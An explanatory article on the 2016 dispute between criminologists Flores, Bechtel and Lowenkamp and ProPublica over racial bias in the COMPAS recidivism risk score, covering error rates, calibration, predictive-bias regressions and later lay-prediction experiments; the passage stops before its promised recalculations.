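# Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp's Rejoinder to ProPublica's COMPAS Analysis

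## May 2016: what ProPublica reported about COMPAS

*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, is a nine-page article in *Federal Probation*, a journal that the Administrative Office of the United States Courts publishes. It responds to an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial product that scores defendants on how likely they are to commit new crimes, which the news organisation ProPublica had released four months earlier, in May 2016. Anthony Flores was at California State University, Bakersfield, Kristin Bechtel at the Crime and Justice Institute, and Christopher Lowenkamp at the Administrative Office's probation and pretrial services office. They concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics. They ran accepted tests for racial bias on the same data and reported no evidence of it. They added that they were not endorsing COMPAS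 or the use of risk scores at sentencing.

### COMPAS and its use in Broward County

Northpointe, now called Equivant, first developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998. It is an actuarial risk assessment, meaning that a fixed statistical rule, instead of someone's unaided judgment, estimates a person's chance of reoffending. The assessment uses 137 questions. Race is not one of them, as Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) noted in *Machine Bias*, the main article of ProPublica's investigation. About a third of the information comes from official records, a third from the defendant's own answers and a third from a scripted interview, according to *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, a study by Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010) for the sheriff of Broward County, Florida.

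Northpointe explained the scoring in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). The scale for general recidivism draws mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. Such scales multiply each item by a weight and add the results. The weights reflect how strongly each item correlated with new offences in Northpointe's study data. The company does not publish the actual calculation.

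The software then converts the sum into a rank. Northpointe took the raw scores of a large comparison sample, the norm group, ranked them from lowest to highest and divided them into ten roughly equal parts. A defendant whose raw score falls in the lowest tenth gets a decile score of 1, and one in the highest tenth gets a 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. An 8 means that a defendant's raw score is higher than those of about 70 percent of the norm group, not that the defendant has an 80 percent chance of a new arrest. Somebody has to track defendants in a particular county and count new arrests to find the arrest rate for an 8 there.

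Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, began using COMPAS in 2008. A court-appointed monitor had overseen its jails since 1994, and the sheriff's office hoped to use the scores to identify people it could safely release before trial, so the county could avoid building another jail. Staff scored nearly everyone soon after booking, except people facing murder or other capital charges, and judges received the scores when they decided on pretrial release. The county did not use them in sentencing. It is hard to tell how much the scores affected even release decisions. The judge who ran most of the hearings told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS in a couple of years.

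In 2010, Blomberg and colleagues found no research that validated COMPAS for predicting missed court dates or new arrests before trial, a gap their own study was meant to help fill. Angwin and colleagues reported that Blomberg's team judged the scores' accuracy "equivalent" across races but did not examine whether Black and white defendants were being placed in different risk categories.

### ProPublica's design

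In 2014 Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, warned that risk scores might be bringing bias into the courts and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not launch a study, and ProPublica decided to do one. There was little earlier research. The largest recent study was by Lowenkamp and Jennifer Skeem of the University of California, Berkeley, who examined a different instrument using data on about 34,000 federal offenders. They found higher average scores for Black offenders and concluded that bias did not explain the difference.

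Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) describe ProPublica's test in a companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who had been scored before trial and dropped those scored at parole, probation or other stages. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records dated up to 1 April 2016 from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Clerks' typing errors can cause mistakes in this matching, and a random check of 400 cases found an error rate of 3.75 percent.

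ProPublica relied on criminal records, so "recidivism" in this dispute means a recorded new arrest or charge within two years of the score. It misses offences that the police never learned about. Larson and colleagues took the two-year window from Northpointe's guide, because the company had built its general recidivism scale to predict a new misdemeanor or felony over that period. They left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date. For violent recidivism they used the FBI's definition, which covers murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

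ProPublica also reduced the three risk categories to two. It counted anyone with a medium or high score (5 or above) as "higher risk" and everyone else as low risk, because the guide said that medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies than low scores". The rejoinder objects to this grouping, among other things, but any count of right and wrong predictions requires a cutoff.

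### The rates, on an invented table

Most of the dispute that followed was about which fraction to look at. Suppose 100 defendants are all scored and then followed for two years.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk score | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Low-risk score | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The **base rate** is the share of the whole group with a new arrest, regardless of their scores. Here it is 40 of 100, or 40 percent.

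The **false positive rate** is the share of people with *no new arrest* who had a higher-risk score. That was 20 of 60 people, or 33 percent. The **false negative rate** is the share of people *with a new arrest* who had a low-risk score. That was 10 of 40 people, or 25 percent.

The **positive predictive value** is the share of people with a higher-risk score who had a new arrest. Of those 50 people, 30 did, or 60 percent. The other 20 are the same people counted as false positives in the false positive rate. They make up 33 percent of everyone who had no new arrest and 40 percent of everyone who got a higher-risk score, and the two figures are easy to confuse.

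**Calibration** means that people rated at the same risk level have the same rate of new arrests in each group. Suppose the table describes men, and 60 percent of those with higher-risk scores and 20 percent of those with low-risk scores had a new arrest. The score is calibrated across the sexes if a table for women shows the same two percentages, however many women are in each row. The requirement is stricter for decile scores, because the arrest rate must be the same in both groups at each score from 1 to 10.

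### The results for Black and white defendants

ProPublica had two full years of records for 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white. Its counts give these rates for arrests of any kind:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

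ProPublica's story centered on the two middle rows of the table. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. Angwin and colleagues opened their article with one case of each kind. An 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle scored 8 and faced no new charges over the next two years. A 41-year-old white man who was arrested for shoplifting and had armed robbery convictions scored 3 and later went to prison for grand theft.

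Larson and colleagues took this way of counting errors from a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release programme, which had found a similar disparity in another commercial instrument. The gap remained when they counted only scores of 8 to 10 as higher risk. The false positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, a smaller difference in percentage points but a larger ratio.

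The bottom row of the table, by contrast, shows that a higher-risk score was followed by a new arrest about as often in both groups, and slightly more often for Black defendants (63 percent) than for white defendants (59 percent). The same holds among people with low scores, where 35 percent of Black and 29 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. ProPublica published these counts too. It summed up the higher-risk figures by writing that the algorithm made mistakes "at roughly the same rate but in very different ways".

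Across defendants of all races, the positive predictive value was 61 percent, which *Machine Bias* called "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip". The right comparison is 45 percent, because about 45 percent of the 7,214 people had a new arrest and flagging people at random would have been right that often. Of those whom COMPAS put at higher risk of violence, 20 percent had a new arrest for violent crime. Angwin and colleagues called the score "remarkably unreliable", but the base rate for violent crime was only about 11 percent. The racial gap in false positive rates was about as wide for violent crime, at 20 percentage points (38 percent for Black and 18 percent for white defendants), as for arrests of any kind, at 21 points.

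### The regression and the data files

ProPublica tested whether Black defendants' scores were higher only because they had longer records or were younger. It used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each factor while the others stay fixed. The outcome was a medium or high score, and the factors were race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanor or a felony, and whether the person was later arrested again. Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score for general recidivism and 77 percent more likely to get a higher score for violence. (The 45 percent here is unrelated to the 45 percent false positive rate.) Age mattered more than race in the general recidivism score, with defendants under 25 being 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score.

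The first of these figures comes from the model's coefficients. The coefficient for Black defendants is 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 1.6. The model's reference case is a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest, and his probability of a higher score is about 18 percent. For an otherwise identical Black man it is about 26 percent, which is 45 percent larger. The proportional increase is smaller for someone who was already likely to get a higher score. For example, the same coefficient raises a probability of 60 percent to 71 percent, an increase of less than a fifth. The 45 percent figure therefore describes a low-risk reference case and is not an average over the county's defendants.

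ProPublica posted its data and code online as *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, and without that there could have been no reanalysis. Different parts of the work used different samples:

- The error rates come from the file of 7,214 people.
- The regression for general recidivism used 6,172 people, because it also needed details of the original criminal case and ProPublica could not always find a matching one. Of these, 3,175 were Black and 2,103 white. The matching regression for violence used 4,020 people.
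- A third set of models, called survival models, used 10,314 people. They track how long each person goes without a new offence and leave out time behind bars, so they can include people with less than two years of records.

The rejoinder's main sample is the 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants from the regression file, 5,278 people in all. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a processing mistake in the two-year files that carried over into the rejoinder's data.

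Larson and colleagues reported a result from their survival models that *Machine Bias* left out. Of two randomly chosen white defendants, the one in the higher risk category reoffended sooner 62.5 percent of the time. For Black defendants, the figure was 62.3 percent. So by May 2016 ProPublica had reported that COMPAS ranked people about equally well within each race. It based its charge of bias on the error rates and the regression.

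### The bill before the Senate

Flores and colleagues gave a practical reason for replying. They thought the United States had a chance, perhaps once in a lifetime, to reform sentencing and "unwind mass incarceration" with support from both parties, and that mistaken beliefs about risk assessment were endangering that chance.

The bill was the Sentencing Reform and Corrections Act of 2015. It would have required the federal Bureau of Prisons to classify every inmate by risk of recidivism and to use the result in assigning job training, education or drug treatment, according to Brookings' *Criminal justice reform: evidence-based policy with bipartisan appeal*. Lower-risk prisoners who finished such programmes could earn credits towards early release. Michigan Public (2015) traced this proposal to two senators, John Cornyn, a Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat. The Brennan Center,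 a law and policy institute, described growing support for the bill among conservatives, progressives, police and business leaders, although the Senate's majority leader had not said whether he would allow a vote. The bill did not pass, but in 2018 another one, the First Step Act, included a proposal to expand the use of risk assessment tools, according to The Marshall Project's *Is the First Step Act Real Reform* (2018).

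All this concerned people already in federal prison, not pretrial release in Fort Lauderdale. But ProPublica had followed *Machine Bias* with an article on the Senate bill, which Pacific Standard reprinted as *Should We Rank Prisoners by 'Risk Score'?*. David Patton, who chaired the federal defenders' legislative committee, said in the article that he doubted anyone could measure factors such as family ties or employment for a person in prison. He also wondered whether a new tool would "exhibit similar racial biases of current tools". Flores and colleagues quoted the passage as evidence of the harm they feared, in which a finding about one company's scores in one county became a reason to distrust a tool that did not yet exist.

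## July 2016: the criminologists' objections and ProPublica's answers

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp were circulating a draft reply about seven weeks after *Machine Bias* appeared. Its text is undated, but the file name of a copy on an Alaska state website suggests 11 July 2016. The draft contains the same five objections, tests for bias and conclusion as the article that *Federal Probation* published in September.

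The biggest change in September was the addition of two tables of false positive and false negative rates. The draft had none, although its title begins with those terms. Flores and colleagues also rewrote the opening to allow that the existing justice system might be biased against poor minorities, and to argue that risk tools could reduce that bias. They cut the draft's statement about the reporters, "aren't inferring that they had an agenda", but kept the advice that followed it, which was to report research news and leave the making of it to others. The statement had fitted poorly with a passage in both versions in which they accuse ProPublica of "data torturing", or hunting through results for something significant that makes one's point.

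ProPublica wrote its published answers mostly in response to Northpointe, which had released its own 37-page critique. They included a plain-language reply for general readers and a technical response to each of the company's points. Several of those points overlap with the criminologists', so the answers apply to both. Julia Angwin also annotated a copy of the criminologists' paper, and a 2019 course book on the ethics and governance of AI lists the annotated copy as *Pro Publica comments on "False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses"*.

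### The sample and the cutoff

The criminologists objected that Northpointe built its recidivism scales for people already on probation or parole, while ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. They pointed to a 2009 validation study, which ProPublica had also cited, that describes the scales as predicting new offences among probationers. Pretrial tools usually predict other things, such as whether a defendant will turn up in court, and ProPublica had left arrests for missed court dates out of its count. It had also obtained scores for people on probation and parole but set them aside. The criminologists thought that testing the scales on the wrong population was enough on its own to discredit ProPublica's analysis.

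ProPublica answered that the county's data show each person's legal status at the time of scoring, and that it kept the pretrial scores because Broward used the scores mainly for pretrial decisions. That is a good answer for a study of Broward County. Flores and colleagues agreed that the county gave these scales to pretrial defendants. They said they did not mean to address that practice, but their objection is about that practice. Their reanalysis found no bias using the same pretrial defendants, so the objection counts against that finding too. The objection does limit how far ProPublica's result extends, because pretrial scores from one county are weak evidence about people whom other agencies score on probation.

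Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also objected that ProPublica had forced three risk categories into two. They wrote that COMPAS gives probabilities, and that expecting it to say who will reoffend is like expecting an insurance agent to know who will crash. They also criticized ProPublica for only grouping medium scores with high ones. They said the standard practice is to run the analysis twice, once with the medium group joined to the high group and once with it joined to the low group.

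ProPublica again cited Northpointe's own guide to justify its grouping and said that the disparity became "starker" with the higher cutoff. It had already published the calculation with the higher cutoff in May, so the charge that it skipped a step is wrong. The guide supports the grouping less strongly than ProPublica suggested, because the quoted line is about why medium scores interest "supervision agencies", and these scores went to pretrial judges. But the disparity appears at both cutoffs, so it does not depend much on which one is used.

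The insurance comparison doesn't make the error rates irrelevant either. It is still reasonable to ask whether accident-free drivers in one group pay high premiums more often than accident-free drivers in another, even though nobody expects an insurer to foresee each crash. The criminologists do have a point about ProPublica's language, because it wrote of people "wrongly" labelled as future criminals. About a quarter of the defendants in the high-risk category had no new arrest, as expected for a category that means roughly a 75 percent chance of rearrest, and no single such case shows that the score was mistaken.

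### Mean scores and the testing standards

Flores and colleagues' third objection was that ProPublica had equated a difference in average scores with bias. They wrote that this equation was "not true—not true at all". They were right in principle, because an accurate score will be higher on average for a group with a higher rate of rearrest. When Northpointe made the same argument, ProPublica called it "true, but not the whole story".

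ProPublica's main finding, however, compared Black and white defendants who had the same outcome, and most of what it had published did not compare averages. But in its technical response, ProPublica described "the question at hand" as whether higher scores were "distributed unequally between black and white defendants", a comparison that cannot show bias.

ProPublica's plain-language reply compared the share of defendants rated higher risk with the share who were arrested again. COMPAS rated 59 percent of Black defendants higher risk, and 51 percent had a new arrest. For white defendants, the figures were 35 and 39 percent. ProPublica concluded that the software had put too many Black defendants and too few white defendants in the higher-risk group. That conclusion depends heavily on the cutoff. If only scores of 8 to 10 count as high risk, the shares fall to about 27 percent of Black defendants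 and 11 percent of white defendants, based on the counts in the rejoinder. Both shares are far below the groups' arrest rates, but that would not be a reason to conclude that COMPAS underestimates risk for everyone.

Flores and colleagues then accused ProPublica of ignoring, and apparently not knowing about, the accepted rules for testing for bias. They meant the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and two other professional bodies, one for psychologists and one for specialists in educational measurement, have published jointly since 1966.

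The 2014 edition speaks of predictive bias when the relation between test scores and some other variable differs between groups, according to the passage that Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, quote from it. One way to check is to fit a regression of this form:

Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂M + b₃XM

Here Y is the outcome, X is the score and M marks group membership (0 for one group, 1 for the other). If b₂ is not zero, the groups have different intercepts, so people with the same score have different expected outcomes depending on their group. If b₃ is not zero, the slopes differ, so an extra point on the score corresponds to a different change in the expected outcome for each group. If both are zero, the same line fits both groups and there is no predictive bias. In Aguinis and Culpepper's example of college admission, no bias means that Black and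 white applicants with the same SAT score have the same predicted grades. The *Standards* also mention a second approach, which is to fit one common line and check whether any group falls systematically above or below it.

ProPublica's replies to Northpointe do not discuss the *Standards*, which is a real omission, but the accusation goes too far. ProPublica had asked whether the gap in risk between high and low scorers was the same for Black and white defendants, because otherwise "a high score means something different" for each group. This amounts to asking whether the slopes are the same. Larson and colleagues had also cited the 2016 study by Skeem and Lowenkamp, which the rejoinder presents as a model of how to apply the *Standards*.

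The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* also do not reduce fairness to this one test. AERA's briefing on the new edition describes a fairness chapter that also covers access for everyone in the intended population and the removal of irrelevant influences on performance. For their slope test, Flores and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, which used billions of simulated samples to show that the usual procedure tends to miss slope differences that exist and to find intercept differences in favour of minority groups where there may be none. That makes it an odd paper to cite for a finding of no difference, although the simulations dealt with admissions and employment tests, and it is unclear how far they apply to arrest data.

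### The p-value and the reversed regression

In the last of their five objections, Flores and colleagues criticized ProPublica for treating a difference as a finding when it was not statistically significant. In one of its survival models, ProPublica tested whether a higher score raised the risk of a new arrest equally for Black and white defendants. The difference it found had a p-value of 0.0578, meaning that if there were really no difference, chance would still produce one at least this large about 6 percent of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5 percent. Flores and colleagues argued that with more than 10,000 people, ProPublica should have used a threshold of 0.1 percent, because even trivial differences reach significance in large samples.

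The critics were right about this. The technical response repeats that Black defendants with higher scores were "less risky than comparable white defendants" and does not mention the p-value. However, a stricter threshold favors the critics' conclusion that there was no difference, because it makes any difference harder to find. Their better suggestion was to report the size of a difference with a confidence interval, though their own regression tables mark significance with asterisks and give no intervals.

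ProPublica made a clearer mistake when it defended the same idea with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio here is the share of rearrested people who had a higher-risk score, divided by the same share among people who were not rearrested. By ProPublica's counts, it is about 2.2 for white defendants and 1.6 for Black defendants, so a higher-risk score raises the odds of a new arrest by a larger factor for a white defendant. ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score "is more likely to recidivate" than a Black defendant with one. But in its own data, 59 percent of white defendants with higher scores were rearrested, compared with 63 percent of Black defendants with higher scores, because Black defendants had a higher overall rearrest rate.

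Outside their five numbered points, Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica's logistic regression used later rearrest as a predictor of the COMPAS score. Since the score comes first, they thought the reporters had confused their independent and dependent variables. ProPublica replied that it was testing whether race was associated with a higher score when other things were equal, not trying to predict who would reoffend, and that it had added later recidivism as another control.

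That is a legitimate use of regression, which does not require variables to be in chronological order. The model compares Black and white defendants with similar ages and records and the same outcome, but it can't show that COMPAS overstates the risk of Black defendants. Rearrest within two years is a crude measure of risk. Of two people who both avoid rearrest, one may have had a 20 percent chance of being rearrested and the other 60 percent, and an accurate tool would have scored them differently. The recidivism scale also uses information that the regression left out, such as drug involvement and criminal associates, so the coefficient for race will include the effect of any average difference between Black and white defendants in these factors. ProPublica therefore claimed too much when it told Northpointe that this regression "accounted for the difference in recidivism rates".

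### An error in the plain-language reply

ProPublica misstated its own headline finding in its reply for general readers. It correctly reported that 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest had a higher-risk score. It then described the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest, 349 of whom had higher-risk scores, as though all 1,488 had them. It concluded that 45 percent of "black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", compared with 23 percent of white ones.

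Both 1,795 and 1,488 are counts of people who did *not* reoffend. Among people with higher-risk scores, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants had no new arrest. On the measure ProPublica described, the error rate was slightly higher for white defendants.

The slip also affects a quotation that ProPublica's reply takes from Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, who objected to "a 40% inaccurate result" skewed against a subordinated group. The 40 percent is the share of higher-risk scores that were not followed by a new arrest, and that share is not skewed against that group. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, made ProPublica's case better in the same piece when he said that a system can be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence and still be biased from the point of view of a defendant.

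### The case for actuarial assessment

Flores and colleagues worried that courts would respond to *Machine Bias* by going back to intuition. Researchers have compared statistical rules with professional judgment for decades, and the rejoinder cites Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, and another of 118 studies on sexual offenders. Flores and colleagues write that this research favours actuarial methods over unstructured judgment and that the point is "no longer up for debate". They say it would be "unethical" to abandon the tools because of one poorly informed story.

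This evidence concerns the accuracy of rules in general, so it doesn't establish that COMPAS is a good rule, or that rules treat Black and white defendants more equally than judges do. The authors' case on equality relied on the argument they had added in September, that policing patterns, prosecutors and judges may already be biased and that tools using objective data can reduce this "regardless of the degree of bias". It is fair to insist that critics compare a tool with whatever it would replace, but the rejoinder has no data on the decisions of Broward's judges, so it can't make the comparison either. Biased policing would also distort the arrest records that the tools use and that both sides counted as recidivism.

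Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp declined to endorse COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing. They made no blanket claim about such tools, though they did support risk assessment at some points in the correctional system. They agreed that whether to use a valid tool at all was a matter of social policy. The vendor, equivant, nonetheless recommends the article in its *Response to ProPublica* as a refutation of the claims against COMPAS.

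### Lay people against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018) directly challenged the accuracy argument in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They drew 1,000 defendants at random from ProPublica's file of 7,214 and wrote a short description of each, giving age, sex, current charge and criminal record. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each read 50 descriptions and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, they learned whether they were right. Twenty people judged each defendant, and a second group repeated the exercise with the defendant's race included.

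The average participant was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, used the same data to show that individual accuracy ranged from 38 to 80 percent. When Dressel and Farid took the majority vote of the 20 people who had judged each defendant, accuracy rose to 67 percent, and it was about the same when participants knew the defendant's race.

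Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) explained that Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only the defendant's age and number of prior convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS. They contrasted these two inputs with COMPAS's 137 features. The company, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. That makes the contrast less dramatic, but the two-input formula still did nearly as well as COMPAS.

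Holsinger, Lowenkamp, Flores and five colleagues replied in *Federal Probation* in September 2018 with *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. They argued that the experiment had given lay people an advantage because the descriptions contained almost nothing except strong predictors of recidivism, whereas a judge has to deal with a mass of irrelevant and possibly biasing information. They said that feedback after every answer had also trained the participants, while judges rarely learn how their decisions turned out. They suspected that a task called "Predicting Crime" had attracted people who knew something about the subject, and that the pay ($1, plus a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65 percent) might have led some to look up the best predictors online. They added that COMPAS had still beaten the individual participants by a statistically significant margin.

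The points about pay and hidden expertise are guesses, and the reply contained no new experiment. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, supplied one, with 645 participants and 32,250 predictions. One of the four authors was Jennifer Skeem, who had commented on drafts of both rejoinders. They gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, and used four sets of cases. Two came from Broward County:

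| Share of correct predictions | Any new arrest | New arrest for violence |
|---|---|---|
| People, with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People, without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |

Dressel and Farid's result held up for arrests of any kind, and taking away people's feedback lowered their accuracy by only two points. Feedback mattered a great deal for violent crime. Violent arrests were rare, and participants without feedback kept overestimating the risk even though Lin and colleagues repeatedly told them the base rate. COMPAS was 89 percent accurate for violent crime, but predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence does about as well.

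Lin and colleagues also tested the effect of extra information, using cases from two other states and a different instrument, the LSI-R. They added ten facts about matters such as work and drinking to some descriptions. This hardly changed people's accuracy, but statistical models ranked offenders better with the extra facts. In one of these datasets, the half of the offenders whom participants rated riskiest included 58 percent of those who returned to prison, compared with 50 percent expected for a random half. The half with the highest LSI-R scores included 74 percent. All ten facts were relevant to risk, however, so the experiment did not test Holsinger and colleagues' claim that *irrelevant* information misleads people.

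Bansak found a different weakness in the crowd, overconfidence. He treated the share of the 20 participants who predicted a new crime as a probability and compared it with what happened. The crowd's verdicts were near-unanimous too often, and simple statistical models using the same facts gave more reliable probabilities. This matters if, as Flores and colleagues had insisted, the purpose of a risk tool is to supply probabilities rather than verdicts. But Bansak tested his own models, not COMPAS.

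None of these experiments used judges. The two-input formula is also an actuarial rule, so Dressel and Farid's finding is compatible with everything Meehl and Grove had claimed for such rules, though it is more of a problem for a company selling a proprietary one.

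## September 2016: the published reanalysis and what its numbers show

Flores and colleagues downloaded the two data files behind ProPublica's regressions, prepared the variables with ProPublica's code and dropped everyone who was neither Black nor white. That left 5,278 people for the analysis of any new arrest and 3,967 for the analysis of new arrests for violence, both with two years of follow-up. Since both sides used the same records, their disagreement must come from which tests they chose and how they read the results.

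In this sample, 52 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. For new violent arrests, the figures were 21 and 12 percent. The violence file is not a cross-section of the county's defendants. About 17 percent of the people in it had a new violent arrest, compared with about 11 percent in ProPublica's larger file.

Flores and colleagues used the decile score throughout because it is finer than the three risk categories. They reported that the categories gave the same results. They first tested whether the score ranks people equally well within each race, and then whether a given score means the same chance of a new arrest whatever the person's race.

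### Ranking people within each race

To test how well COMPAS ranked defendants, Flores and colleagues used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had scored higher than a randomly chosen person without one. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC for any arrest was 0.69 among white defendants and 0.70 among Black defendants. For violent arrest, it was 0.68 and 0.70, respectively. They reported that neither difference was statistically significant, but gave no test statistics or confidence intervals for either. By the benchmarks they cite, 0.64 is a medium effect and 0.71 a large one, so COMPAS ranked both groups moderately well.

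This result is consistent with ProPublica's conclusions, although Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp wrote that it contradicts them. ProPublica had reported nearly equal ranking accuracy in May and had based its charge on other figures.

Equal AUCs also don't rule out a simple kind of bias. Suppose Northpointe had added two points to every Black defendant's score and changed nothing else. A Black defendant with a 4 would move to a 6, from low to medium risk, while a white defendant with the same record would stay at 4. Both AUCs would be unchanged, because each is calculated by comparing defendants only with others of the same race, and adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change the order within that group.

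Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, measured how much a within-race comparison can miss, using the decile scores in ProPublica's file of 7,214 people. Within each race, the score separated people with and without new arrests about equally well. The average gap was 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not statistically significant. Across races, however, the chance that a rearrested Black defendant outscored a white defendant with no new arrest was about 27 percentage points higher than the chance that a rearrested white defendant outscored a Black defendant with no new arrest. The AUCs in the rejoinder do not show this gap. The gap does not prove bias, since an accurate score can also produce one when the groups have different rearrest rates.

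Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce also warn, in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, that finding a test equally valid in two groups is no evidence that the same score predicts the same outcome in both. Flores and colleagues cite that paper for their other test of bias, yet they presented the AUC comparison as an accepted way to determine whether a test is biased.

They added a second measure, the dispersion index for risk, which reflects how far apart the arrest rates of the low, medium and high categories lie. For any arrest it was 0.65 for white and 0.70 for Black defendants. For violence the difference was larger, 0.47 against 0.64, so the categories sorted Black defendants better than white ones. (The article gives the index a minimum of one, which cannot be right, as every value it reports is below one.)

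### The four regressions

The second test is the one that could catch the two-point shift. It is the slope and intercept test from the *Standards*, adapted to an outcome that either happens or doesn't. Flores and colleagues fitted four logistic regressions for each outcome:

- Model 1 predicts a new arrest from age, gender and race.
- Model 2 replaces race with the COMPAS score.
- Model 3 includes both race and the score.
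- Model 4 adds an interaction, which lets the effect of each extra point on the score differ by race.

A race effect in Model 3 would mean that the racial groups have different intercepts, and an interaction effect in Model 4 would mean that they have different slopes.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

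| Odds ratio | Any arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Black, without the score (Model 1) | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| Black, with the score (Model 3) | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Each extra point on the score (Model 3) | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Interaction of race and score (Model 4) | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Without the score in the model, Black defendants have 45 percent higher odds of a new arrest than white defendants of the same age and gender. Adding the score reduces the difference to 9 percent, which would turn a 50 percent chance into about 52 percent. The odds ratio for the interaction between race and score is almost exactly 1 for both outcomes. Flores and colleagues concluded that there was no difference in slope or intercept, and that a given score "translates into roughly the same likelihood of recidivism" for both races.

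Controlling for age and gender complicates that conclusion. The classic version of the test includes only the score, the group and their interaction. Flores and colleagues compared Black and white defendants with the same score, age and gender, but their conclusion is about people with the same score. The added controls absorb some of the racial difference. From the counts in the article, the raw odds ratio between Black and white defendants for any arrest is about 1.71, and adjusting for age and gender alone lowers it to 1.45. Without these controls, the 1.09 would probably be somewhat larger too.

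The same table contains a much bigger intercept difference, which the article does not discuss. With the score, age and race held fixed, women's odds of a new arrest were 0.61 times men's, a difference marked as significant in the table. If a man with a certain score had a 50 percent chance of a new arrest, a woman of the same age and race with that score had about a 38 percent chance. By the standard Flores and colleagues applied, this is predictive bias against women. They had set out to test only for racial bias, so this result doesn't contradict their conclusion, but finding "no evidence of racial bias" does not show that the score is free of other biases.

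### What the cited method can and cannot detect

In their simulations of employment tests, Aguinis and colleagues set the true difference between two groups, ran the usual statistical test and counted how often the result was correct. They did this for 3,185,000 combinations of conditions, such as sample size, the reliability of the scores and the share of people in the smaller group, and drew 5,000 samples for each.

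When the slopes differed, the test detected the difference only 56 percent of the time on average. Flores and colleagues had a better chance of detecting a difference because their samples were several times larger than the biggest in the simulation (1,000 people) and their two groups were fairly close in size. But a large sample doesn't guarantee detection. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that a real study of more than 18,000 workers had about a 10 percent chance of detecting the modest slope difference in its own data. Flores and colleagues reported no such calculation, so readers can't tell from the article how large a slope difference the test could have missed. The interactions of 0.99 and 1.01 do suggest that any difference is small.

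The risk in testing for intercept differences is a false alarm, which larger samples make more likely. In one worked example from Aguinis and colleagues, with a typical amount of error in the scores, the false alarm rate rose from 12 percent with 250 people to 46 percent with 1,500, when it should have stayed at 5 percent.

The cause is random error in the score combined with a difference in group averages. Suppose two people both score 6, but one belongs to a group that averages 6 and the other to a group that averages 4. The second person's score is more likely to be too high by chance, so that person's underlying level is probably a bit lower. Group membership therefore adds some information that the score misses, and the regression attributes the difference to the group. On employment tests, where minority applicants tend to have lower averages, this makes the test appear to overpredict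 their performance. Aguinis and colleagues note that the direction reverses when the minority group has the higher average. Black defendants have higher average COMPAS scores, so random error alone could make the score appear to underpredict their rearrest.

### Checking "roughly the same likelihood"

The article's tables allow a closer check of the claim that a score means roughly the same thing for both races. The tests below, which Flores and colleagues did not report, are recalculations from the article's published counts and model statistics.

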